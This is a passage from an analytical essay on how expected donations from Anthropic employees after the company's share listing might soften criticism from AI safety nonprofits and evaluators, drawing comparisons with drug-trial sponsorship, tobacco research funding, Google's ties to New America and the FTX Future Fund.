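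The low case would add less than 3% to the field's current funding and give hardly anyone reason to worry. The high case would nearly quintuple that funding, and AI safety groups probably couldn't spend that much. The donation adviser on LessWrong estimated that funding all AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence arrives would cost about $7 billion in today's money, so much of the money in the high case would probably sit in accounts or be spent on computing power. In the middle case, groups that judge AI companies would get more than four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund is giving to all its grantees this year, which is enough to change which of those groups can hire.

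One independent model somewhat supports the middle case. *Live models & dashboards of anticipated ~AI-wealth going to ~EA* (The Unjournal and David Reinstein, 2026) gives a median estimate of $0.83 billion going from AI fortunes to AI safety and EA groups by the end of 2027, with an 80% range of $0.16 billion to $3 billion. AI tools produced most of the model, and the range reflects variation in its own assumptions, not a tested forecast.

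### Why the money may be smaller or slower

Reich mostly attributes slow giving to wealth advisers. He told Asterisk that they were already encouraging Anthropic employees to leave money in donor-advised funds until they had a strategy. The sponsors of these funds earn fees on money that stays invested, so they have little reason to encourage faster giving. Berger was less concerned, and thought donor-advised funds paid out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted that industry reports show a similar figure, but said the average can hide many accounts that pay out nothing for years. He and the historian Benjamin Soskis also saw why people who expect AI to transform the world might give sooner, since a world of abundance would leave fewer causes to fund.

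David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because "they're busy", but he expected Anthropic's founders to keep their promises eventually. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of EA, was more worried about value drift, where people stop holding the beliefs that led them to promise the money.

There is little agreement on how much will be given. Manifold's prediction market *how much Anthropic money will have been donated to charity?* (2026) put the chance that donations to all causes would total less than $1 billion by the end of 2030 at 32%, and the chance that they would exceed $10 billion at 29%. Only about a dozen people had traded, and the market counts only gifts that its creator can verify, so it would miss secret donations. One commenter guessed that $5 billion would be given but that the market would count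 only $500 million. That guess seems to date from early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at about a quarter of its price at listing. If giving rises in line with the shares, $5 billion becomes about $20 billion, close to the middle case's rate for all causes.

Some earlier pessimism has turned out wrong. When Anthropic was rumoured to be raising money at a $60 billion valuation, the EA Forum user akrolsmir estimated that staff would donate $90 million a year before the match, assuming a fifth of them took part. Someone replied that even this was very optimistic. About half of employees have now joined the programme, and the company is worth 25 times as much. But employees who join have only pledged shares, and the sceptics mainly question how soon working charities will receive the money.

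Other sceptics expect the money to arrive but to do little for Anthropic's opponents. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one commenter predicted that most of it would fund "inoffensive safety research" of the sort AI companies already do. Another pointed to Anthropic's statement that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI. The first commenter was not persuaded and didn't expect the biggest Anthropic donors to fund efforts to bring about a pause.

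### Groups are already acting on the expectation

In July 2026, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) calls this a "one-off surge" and gives growing expectations of future giving as the main reason. Berger told Asterisk that if other donors will soon fill the best funding gaps in global health, fewer may remain later, so Coefficient's money does more good now. He also wants charities to grow in time to use the expected donations. The decision had nothing to do with anyone's opinion of Anthropic, and it is the clearest case so far of expected AI money changing a large decision.

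Coefficient is also expanding its AI grants quickly, but for a different reason. Its September post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* stresses that transformative AI may come soon and the world isn't ready.

Smaller organisations are preparing more cautiously. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has arranged a supply chain for many more phones. They will be useful even if the Anthropic money never comes. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy, but said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

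Individual donors had started thinking this way before the listing. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued on the EA Forum that people who share the Anthropic donors' priorities should give before those donors arrive. If a charity will get $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year, a donor with $200,000 could split the gift evenly between the two years or give it all now. Compared with splitting it, giving it all now raises this year's budget by 9% and lowers next year's by only 1%. The charity can also use the early money to hire and train people so that it is ready to spend the $10 million well.

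Kaufman's argument depends on the new donors wanting to fund the same charities as existing donors. It works well for malaria nets and probably for research into how AI models work, but not for a group like PauseAI US if Anthropic's staff never support it. Such a group can't count on a large increase in donations next year, and its current donors have no reason to think their gifts will matter less once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares.

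## How expected donations could soften criticism

GiveDirectly and Coefficient Giving have both changed their plans because of money they expect others to give, and neither had to change its opinion of Anthropic to do so. Such planning does not by itself weaken criticism of the company, but expected donations could do so in other ways. A group might hold back criticism in the hope of a gift. Donors, or funds and advisers acting for them, might pass over groups that criticise Anthropic. Critics might also think more kindly of Anthropic because they know its people, in which case the gifts would hardly matter. These routes would leave different evidence, and a rule that blocks one may not affect the others.

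### Anticipatory self-censorship

For expected donations to soften a nonprofit's criticism of Anthropic, its managers only have to believe that Anthropic's staff may donate and that criticism would make a donation less likely. Nobody at Anthropic has to ask for anything, or even know that the nonprofit exists. The nonprofit might withhold a report entirely, but smaller changes seem more likely. It might cut a harsh sentence from a summary, delay a blog post until after a funding round, or replace "Anthropic" with "AI companies" in a complaint.

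Fundraisers already do milder versions of this. The adviser who found that most Anthropic staff would rather defer to funds also wrote, from experience with other large donors, that charities fairly often describe a project to suit potential funders. A charity that wants to reduce the suffering of chickens may pitch its work as climate policy. The same post quotes a foundation employee who noticed that people seemed to agree with his ideas and laugh at his jokes more because of his job. Laughing at a funder's jokes is far less serious than burying a finding, but it suggests that people adjust to donors without being told to.

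Besides a softened draft, the best evidence of self-censorship would be testimony from someone who said they cut a passage because of the money. Without either, one could compare groups that could accept Anthropic money with similar groups that refuse it. If hopes of donations were softening criticism, only the first set should have become milder about Anthropic as the listing approached. The groups' treatment of OpenAI would be a useful check, because a group that becomes milder about every AI company at once may just have changed its mind about AI. The check is imperfect because the OpenAI Foundation now gives grants too.

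### Donor selection

Donors can shift the balance of a field within a few years just by following their sincere preferences. Suppose an evaluator and a campaign group each have a budget of $4 million. If gifts from Anthropic staff help the evaluator's budget grow by 40% a year while the campaigners' budget grows by 5%, then after three years the evaluator has $11 million and the campaigners have $4.6 million. The campaigners' share of the combined budget has fallen from half to 30%, but because their own budget grew every year, they would struggle to persuade anyone that donors had punished them.

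Transformer quotes Holden Karnofsky arguing for safety measures that companies can keep adding without slowing down, which hints at what these donors may prefer. Someone who finds this persuasive will probably fund tests before a campaign for a pause, and may do so without considering the share price. An EA Forum commenter quoted in the same article predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", a motive that could lead to the same grants.

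Some of the selection happens before anyone has money to give. People who think nobody should build advanced AI mostly don't apply for jobs at Anthropic, so its staff were always likely to believe that a careful company can build it safely.

Detecting donor selection would require several years of budgets, sorted by what each group recommends. Slow growth among critics wouldn't be enough to show it, since a critical group might grow slowly because it is badly run. The evidence would be stronger if the budgets of two groups with similar staff and records diverged after one of them turned against Anthropic.

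### Intermediaries that guess what their donors want

A fund manager chooses grants on behalf of donors and usually wants to keep them. If forty of a fund's donors work at Anthropic, the manager might guess that they would mind a grant to a harsh critic of the company, and turn down the critic's application even though it is good. Some of the forty might have been glad to fund the work, but they never hear about the application, so they can't correct the guess. The fund could become more protective of Anthropic than Anthropic's own employees are. Critics can also make the same guess and not apply.

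Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", Transformer reported. A fund might turn her group down to protect its relations with Anthropic, or because it thought her campaigns ineffective. The grant officers' notes could help settle the matter if they covered how donors would react. Outsiders could also compare the grants that funds make on behalf of Anthropic employees with the gifts those employees make directly. If the employees gave directly to many more critics than the funds did, the funds would seem more timid than their donors.

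Some of the intermediaries work at Anthropic. In an online discussion about staff equity, one employee described spending much of the year on tax and donation planning and helping colleagues with theirs, and mentioned "very substantial, largely still confidential" arrangements. A colleague who gives advice has no clients to lose, but the advice may well reflect views common in the office. The writer Jasmine Sun, quoted by Shultz, spoke to dozens of employees and found that when they talked about the listing, they most often discussed where to direct the stock in their donation accounts. People who discuss their giving at work will probably choose more similar recipients than people who decide alone.

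### Workplaces, friendships and careers

Social ties can affect what a critic thinks even when no donation is expected. Someone who has worked with Anthropic's researchers, or lives with one, may trust the company more than a stranger would. That trust may be justified, because friends know things that strangers don't. The critic's opinion is still honest, so this kind of influence is the hardest to distinguish from ordinary agreement.

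People move between the groups involved. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the grantmaker to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. At Open Philanthropy, he had led a team studying how dangerous AI might be. He showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, but stressed that he spoke only for himself. There is no sign that either organisation asked for changes. In the later discussion, he said that he planned to accept Anthropic stock for the time being despite the conflict of interest, and that an employee without stock could still be biased by a salary or by not wanting to annoy people.

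Evaluators have similar ties. In November 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a collection of twelve research organisations, called on AI companies in an open letter to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same people recurring among its members. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy.

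These careers show that the field is small, but not whether its ties soften or sharpen criticism of Anthropic. Guidelight's other co-founder, Steven Adler, told *Fortune* that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler and Hedley both used to work with OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, and may have friendships and grudges from that work.

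Hoping for a job could soften criticism in much the same way as hoping for a donation. A nonprofit researcher who would like to join Anthropic in two years has a personal reason to stay polite, and a rule about accepting donations wouldn't remove it. If the people who assessed Anthropic most mildly went on to work there unusually often, that would be suspicious, though it could also mean that people tend to apply to companies they admire. Groups that refuse donations from Anthropic's staff but know many of them would provide better evidence. If those groups were as mild as groups that hope for donations, the explanation would more likely be friendship, careers or agreement than money.

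### The "Moloch" essay

An essay on the EA Forum in March 2026 tried to combine several of these routes in one argument. Its author described effective altruism as a Moloch that nobody chose. Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for a competitive trap in which everyone acts sensibly and the result is bad for all of them. The author conceded that the name only loosely fit a community whose members cooperate, and preferred the term "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains influence over the bodies meant to control it.

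EA's way of ranking causes put AI safety near the top, which drew people with EA views into AI companies. Some of those companies became enormously valuable and made their employees rich, and the employees now give through funds and advisers that EA built. Some of the money goes to groups that evaluate the companies where the donors work. Nobody designed this loop, but the author didn't think that excused anyone, since donors, managers and grantmakers all make deliberate choices.

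According to the essay, the loop is hard for people inside it to see. Anthropic employees gradually absorb the company's idea of AI safety, and to them this feels like learning. They can't easily check this idea against results, because nobody can count prevented AI catastrophes the way a charity counts malaria nets. The field relies on expert judgement instead, and many of the experts work at AI companies or EA-funded groups. The author thought EA was good at asking whether a project was cost-effective but might struggle to ask whether donors had shaped its idea of cost-effectiveness.

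The author identifies the step from many people's donations to capture as the weakest part of the argument, since a community that funds what it believes in hasn't obviously been captured by anyone. The author answers that capture begins when a funding relationship makes a group less able to produce findings that threaten the funder's interests, even if the group has no such findings at the moment. On this view, a drug company that pays for the institute testing its drugs has created a problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest.

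This definition is useful because it doesn't imply that anyone is lying. But it makes capture almost the same thing as a serious conflict of interest, so a group could be captured without having softened its criticism. Capacity is also hard to observe. One practical measure is how long a group could pay its staff if every donor it might offend left at once. A nonprofit that gets 10% of its budget from Anthropic employees and has a year's reserves can publish more or less what it likes, but one that gets 70% and has two months' reserves would put most of its jobs at risk by publishing criticism of the company.

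The essay is less convincing near the end, where the author asks whether the movement could fund work that seriously threatened its most powerful members. According to the author, a captured system would reply that it wouldn't need to, because those members have good aims. But a healthy system whose donors did have good aims might give the same answer.

The author gave several reasons the worry could be wrong. Governments were paying for more AI safety work, through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the offices that enforce the EU's AI Act. The Hewlett, MacArthur, Sloan and Templeton foundations, all from outside EA, had begun to fund the field. EA's grantmakers might also have conflict-of-interest rules good enough to prevent the effect, though the author didn't know and asked better-informed readers to reply. METR's independence and the existence of the discussion itself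 suggested that the effect wasn't yet complete. The essay included predictions for the next five years so that people could check its argument.

One reader complained that talk of traps was too lenient on Anthropic, because the company was making "an active and unforced decision to make things worse". The author agreed that Anthropic had a choice, but was more concerned about how donations from its employees would affect the groups overseeing the company. Another commenter thought that in any internal EA dispute, the side more compatible with money and status gains power, because the movement has only persuasion to counter those incentives.

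### A simple model of the cost of speaking

The essay doesn't estimate how strong the pressure on any one group might be. A rough formula helps:

Expected cost of speaking = chance of a gift × size of the gift × proportion by which criticism cuts that chance

Suppose the managers of a nonprofit with an annual budget of $4 million see a 30% chance of a $10 million gift, and think that publishing a critical report would lower that chance to 20%. The expected gift would fall from $3 million to $2 million, a loss equal to a quarter of the annual budget. These numbers are hypothetical. Nobody has measured how much criticism lowers the chance of a gift from Anthropic's staff, and it may have no effect.

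Self-censorship depends on what the managers believe, so a false rumour that Anthropic employees resent critics would have the same effect as a true one. A few employees could weaken such a rumour by publicly donating to a critic.

The table shows how the result changes with different donors.

| Possible donors | Effect of criticism | Expected cost of speaking |
|---|---|---|
| One, who might give $10 million | chance falls from 30% to 20% | $1 million |
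| Twenty, who might each give $500,000 | every donor's chance falls from 30% to 20% | $1 million |
| The same twenty | five donors' chances fall from 30% to 20%; the rest don't mind | $250,000 |
| One who might give $10 million, and another who might give $5 million and likes criticism | the first donor's chance falls from 30% to 20%; the second's rises from 20% to 40% | nothing |
| One, who might give $10 million but probably won't | chance falls from 3% to 2% | $100,000 |

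Having many donors doesn't lower the expected cost if they all react in the same way, but it makes it much less likely that a critic gets nothing. With one possible donor, the chance of getting nothing is 80%. With twenty who decide independently, it is about 1%, even if the report puts off every one of them. The expected cost falls when donors disagree about criticism, as in the third row. Twenty donors who all follow the same adviser are closer to the first row.

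A donor who rewards criticism can fully offset the donations a critic risks losing. The Astralis Foundation could become such a donor if it decides to fund oversight of AI companies.

The last row suggests that self-censorship and donor selection mostly affect different groups. A campaign like PauseAI US has little to lose by attacking Anthropic, because it never expected large donations from the company's employees. Evaluators and alignment researchers are more tempted to keep quiet, because those employees are likely to admire their work and may fund it. Unfortunately, their criticism would also be the most technically credible.

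The model leaves out what a group could lose by staying silent. The EA Forum commenter who doubted that industry donors would act against the companies their money comes from also warned that groups taking that money risked "losing public credibility". That would be particularly damaging for an evaluator, whose reports are worth little if readers think it softens them. The model also assumes that a group either criticizes or stays silent, when it might keep most of its chance of a gift by toning a report down a little. And plenty of people would publish a critical finding even if it cost $1 million, because they think it is their job.

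### How well the argument stands up

Anthropic's employees disagree about the company. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the protesters included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit the company in September over safety. The Moloch essay anticipated the objection that employees disagree, and replied that donor selection needs only enough agreement to tilt the funding.

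The company's donors are probably less varied than its size suggests, because most of the money expected from employee pledges and the match comes from early staff. Nolan notes that most early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. In the same online discussion of staff equity, one employee described their donation preferences as "extremely correlated" with those of colleagues who hold far more stock. That is one person's impression, but it is consistent with Nolan's account. These donors might still fund critics, since people who joined because they feared AI may be the most willing to pay for scrutiny.

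There is some evidence that Anthropic staff will fund limits on their own industry. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 political donations from them, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. Much of the money went to candidates such as Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who favour stricter AI rules than their opponents. The average of over $12,500 per donor implies about 70 donors, a small part of the workforce. Anthropic also backs stricter rules and has funded campaigns for them, so these donors were acting in line with their employer's position. A large gift to a group that calls Anthropic reckless would be much stronger evidence.

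Some safety groups have continued to criticise Anthropic publicly. The day before the listing, when expectations of Anthropic money were near their highest, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the organisation had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using safety as branding while it races to build dangerous systems. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed, but his signature is weak evidence against self-censorship because his institute had little to lose. The Center for AI Safety's signature is stronger evidence, because it does technical research that Anthropic staff might well have funded. The groups that didn't sign may have kept quiet for the sake of donations, or they may have thought the statement unfair.

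A deeper objection is that effective altruists may simply fund and say what they believe. Before Anthropic's stock was worth anything, many of them already thought a safety-minded company should build advanced AI, so the money can't have caused that belief. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, criticizes the movement partly for its beliefs, arguing that it is too open to handing the future to AI as well as too close to AI companies. The first criticism doesn't depend on the value of Anthropic's shares.

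Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of EA, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry, because they understand it. He also thought paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

The objection about sincere belief answers the charge of self-censorship well, but it doesn't do much to answer concerns about donor selection, because donors can choose groups that sincerely agree with them. If donors fund ten groups that share their view, the groups' agreement gives an outsider much weaker evidence than the same agreement among ten unconnected groups. It can therefore mislead a regulator even if everyone involved is honest.

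Employees who donate stock may still have reason to protect Anthropic, even though they no longer profit personally when the donated shares rise. In the earlier example, an early employee with $10 million of stock gives half of it to charity and draws a $15 million match. Before the gift, a 10% fall in the share price would have cost the employee $1 million. Afterwards, it would cost them $500,000 on the half they kept, and it would cost the charitable account $2 million if the sponsor had not yet sold the shares. An employee who cares about what that account can do may now have more reason to want a high price, though a less selfish reason. If the founders keep their pledges, they will still own an average of about $4 billion of stock each at the offer price.

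Stock held for charity can also give funders a financial interest in Anthropic. Bass (2026), in a polemical post on X, argued that the evaluator METR can't judge Anthropic independently because its funding depends on a foundation that holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock. He was referring to the stock that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved into a nonprofit, though they haven't disclosed how much they moved. He concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

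That goes too far even if Bass's figure is right. Suppose a damning report lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%, and the evaluator could have expected to receive 1% of the money the foundation lost. The foundation would lose $70 million and the evaluator $700,000, probably spread over many years of grants. Anthropic's shares fell by much more than 1% in the two trading days after their debut. Bass's argument applies more strongly to the foundation, which would lose the full $70 million and also decides which evaluators to pay.

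## What earlier cases show about funders and their critics

Most of Anthropic's staff can't give away much stock yet, so people who worry about their donations rely mainly on examples from other industries and from EA's past. Medicine has the best evidence, because companies and independent researchers have often tested the same treatments. Cases in which a particular critic came into conflict with a funder's interests are closer to Anthropic's situation, but most of what outsiders know about them comes from emails, lawsuits and personal accounts.

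### Company-funded drug trials

The best-known review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Lundh and colleagues updated it in 2017. The reviewers found 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

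Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies of a treatment found that it worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first result and low quality for the second. Only four papers compared findings about harms, too few to show anything.

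The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, a problem that a reader who checked only the methods would have missed.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Companies may simply pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, so the study compared trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same rivals. For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

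Most of this gap arose because trials that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The gap shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials publicly in advance.

The results of more recent industry-funded trials still tend to favour their sponsors. Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, counted 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. These percentages could reflect bias, sponsors' skill at picking good drugs, or both, and they include no comparison with fully independent trials.

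None of these numbers gives a sensible estimate of how much Anthropic-derived money would soften a report on Anthropic. A drug company chooses the trial, often supplies some of its authors, and stands to sell more of the drug if the results are good. An Anthropic engineer who recommends a grant from a donor-advised fund doesn't choose the research or supply authors, and has a weaker financial interest in the result. The finding about publication is more relevant, because an evaluator could favor Anthropic by withholding critical reports even if everything it published was accurate.

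### What sponsors choose to study

Sponsors can also influence a field by deciding what it studies. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises a 2018 review of the evidence by Fabbri and colleagues. They found 36 articles, which were too varied to combine into a single effect size. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and found that companies favoured questions about things they could sell. Seven used internal company documents to show how industries had steered whole fields towards topics that helped their policy and legal positions. The other ten asked researchers about their experiences, and most of the researchers knew that sponsors could affect their priorities.

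Food companies tend to fund studies of single nutrients, which they can add to products and advertise, more than studies of whole diets. In one analysis of research funded by Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre, over 40% of the work was about physical activity. Exercise affects obesity, so the studies could all be sound and still draw attention away from sugary drinks.

The pattern doesn't appear everywhere. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) found no significant difference in topics between industry-funded and other long-term studies of nutrition and obesity. Few of the studies disclosed food industry sponsors, though, so a real difference might not have shown up.

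This evidence applies to Anthropic better than the drug trials do, because a donor can shift which topics a field studies without having any say over its findings. But a soft drink company funds exercise research partly because it helps sell soft drinks, while many Anthropic donors will fund model testing because they think it prevents disasters. That motive matters when judging the donors, but it makes little difference to a researcher who can't find a grant to study how to halt AI.

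### Tobacco companies

Critics of industry money turn most readily to the analogy of tobacco, which involves the most deliberate deception. In 1954 tobacco companies ran full-page advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protected public health. They also set up a research funder, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council said it had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

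*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that lawyers, not scientists, often chose the council's projects, and that they rejected proposals acknowledging that smoking was dangerous. They liked research that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the research the council funded was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco.

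In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles. Of the 39 that concluded passive smoking was harmless, 29 were by authors with tobacco industry ties. After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, they found that the odds of that conclusion were about 88 times higher for authors with industry ties. The estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 16 to 477, but even the low end is very large. This association doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry sought out scientists who already doubted the evidence.

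Tobacco companies sometimes punished critics too. Law students at the University of Toronto helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Imperial Tobacco then withdrew its usual funding for the law faculty's annual conference, a move Abdalla and Abdalla call retribution.

Tobacco is a poor guide to Anthropic's intentions. The cigarette companies privately accepted that smoking caused cancer and publicly denied it, while Anthropic warned investors about human extinction in its prospectus. But *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* points out that researchers could work out how the industry shaped its science only because millions of pages of internal documents became public. Before that, an outsider would mostly have seen ordinary grants to respected scientists. So a lack of visible pressure from Anthropic's donors is only weak reassurance, although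 it isn't evidence of hidden pressure either.

### Google and New America

The Intercept (2017) reported that Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given $21 million over the years to New America, a think tank in Washington. New America also housed Open Markets, a team led by Barry Lynn that campaigned against monopolies, including Google.

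In June 2016 Senator Elizabeth Warren was the main speaker at an Open Markets conference. New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, was about to meet Google's top lobbyist and wanted to know why nobody had warned Google. She told Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with the company, and wrote, "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others."

A year later, the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Open Markets published a 150-word statement praising the fine. According to the *New York Times*, Schmidt told Slaughter he was unhappy about the statement, which disappeared from New America's website for a while. A couple of days later, Slaughter told Lynn his team would have to leave. The team had nearly ten full-time staff as well as unpaid fellows, according to Benton's *Google Critic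 Ousted From New America*, a summary of the *Times* story. New America fired Lynn at the end of August.

Slaughter denied that Google had anything to do with Lynn's departure. In a statement, New America (2017) blamed his "repeated refusal to adhere to New America's standards of openness and institutional collegiality". Slaughter added that Google had known about Open Markets' position for years. Schmidt also denied a connection, as Farrell noted in *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee*. Lynn wrote in emails at the time that he understood Google's reaction to be the reason. The Intercept found no sign in them that he was dismissive of his colleagues, but it didn't think the emails settled the matter.

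The 2016 email is better evidence than the dismissal, because the email's meaning is clear while the reason for the dismissal is still in dispute. In the email, Slaughter, the head of the nonprofit New America, told a critic that his work put other people's funding at risk. The published emails show no threat from Google. Slaughter was worried about money that New America already received and money it hoped to get.

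Something similar could easily happen at a nonprofit that expects Anthropic money, particularly one with several programmes. A researcher who wants to publish a harsh report on Anthropic might have no funding at stake, but colleagues in other programmes might. A group that only campaigns against AI companies has no such colleagues. The analogy is weaker for gifts from ordinary employees, who have no lobbyist for a chief executive to meet. It fits the founders better, since each could give billions and a nonprofit's staff would know which donor they had annoyed.

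New America is also a single case that became public, so it can't show how often such things happen. Lynn and his team kept criticising Google after the break, as an independent organisation called the Open Markets Institute.

### Universities and technology companies

Abdalla and Abdalla also looked at who pays for academic research on AI ethics, using the published CVs and web pages of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could determine, 19 (58%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. The number rose to 32 when they included people whom a company had employed or supported as students.

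Other numbers in the same study make it doubtful that the 58% figure shows the industry bought its critics, as is often claimed. Among all the AI professors with known funding, 48 of 83 (also 58%) had received company grants or awards, so ethics researchers were no more likely than other AI researchers to have had this money. Funding was unknown for another 16 ethics researchers, and if none of them had received company money, the figure for ethics researchers would fall to 39%.

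Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so they measured a conflict of interest but not its effects. They say they can't prove technology companies meant to influence anyone. They think the money distorts research anyway, because professors who need grants will adjust their projects to suit the people who award them. That is plausible, and similar to the worry about nonprofits and Anthropic, but their data don't test it.

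Studies of social media come slightly closer to measuring an effect. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They found that 49% had at least one tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through recent funding, collaboration or employment. Readers could have learned of a tie from only 20% of the papers themselves. The lead author, Joseph Bak-Coleman, also questioned the independence of the AI Evaluator Forum, so he is taking part in the argument over AI evaluators as well as supplying evidence for it.

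Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This is what one would expect if companies preferred research that blamed users. But the study couldn't show whether company ties had changed researchers' interests or companies had chosen researchers who already had them. It compared topics, not conclusions. It also counted any collaboration with a company's employees as a tie, and many researchers need to collaborate to get data.

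An earlier paper, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), explains how the second possibility could bias a field. As in donor selection, a company finds researchers whose views and methods already suit it, pays them and leaves them alone. Those researchers publish more than their unfunded colleagues, win promotion, and then review papers and train students.

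But a company has one research budget and one set of interests. In the social media study, the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of company support. Gifts from thousands of Anthropic employees would probably be that concentrated only if most of the employees followed the same few advisers.

### FTX and the Future Fund

EA groups have expected a fortune from a single company before. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund to pay for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund, which William MacAskill advised, planned to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million. In November the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

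Before the collapse, much of the movement treated Bankman-Fried as a success story. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people with EA views, held him up as an example of someone who had gone into business to donate. In March 2023, *Time* magazine reported that several EA leaders had been warned about him from 2018 onwards, in some cases by people who had left his trading firm. The warnings concerned his honesty and management, not the theft of FTX customers' money.

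Some EA leaders may have ignored the warnings about Bankman-Fried because they wanted his donations. But large investment firms also trusted him, and they were risking their own money, not hoping for grants. EA leaders may also have taken the warnings for an ordinary falling-out between business partners. The movement failed to examine a major donor properly, but the episode doesn't show how much of that failure was due to money.

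People in the movement criticised the effects of the money while it was still arriving. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an essay prompted by the expected Anthropic donations, lists seven posts from that period, most of them from between March and May 2022. One, "The Vultures Are Circling", warned that people were pretending to share EA's values to get grants. Others raised concerns about waste, appearances and distorted thinking. Judging by their titles, all seven were about how abundant money was affecting the movement, not whether the donor was trustworthy. The list is one writer's selection, so other posts may have raised that question.

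The FTX Future Fund's money depended on one man and a company that turned out to be a fraud, whereas Anthropic's shares trade publicly and its donors include thousands of people whose gifts to donor-advised funds are irrevocable. The most important difference for criticism is that several EA-funded groups have the job of investigating Anthropic, while almost no EA group in 2022 had the job of investigating cryptocurrency exchanges. If those groups went quiet about Anthropic, they would be failing at their main work, and outsiders would be more likely to notice.

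### Fear of criticising EA funders

People in EA complained about the influence of its funders well before Anthropic's shares were worth much. The best-known complaint came from Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford and Cambridge. Their 2021 paper, "Democratising Risk", attacked the methods of their own field. Cremer recalled in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that EAs both funded and staffed that field, and that disagreeing with their assumptions had become exhausting.

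Cremer and Kemp went through 28 versions of their paper and consulted more than 20 reviewers. They reported that some senior scholars had tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending important funders, and had told them privately that criticising central figures in EA could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Cremer and Kemp didn't name the scholars and said they didn't know whether the fears were justified.

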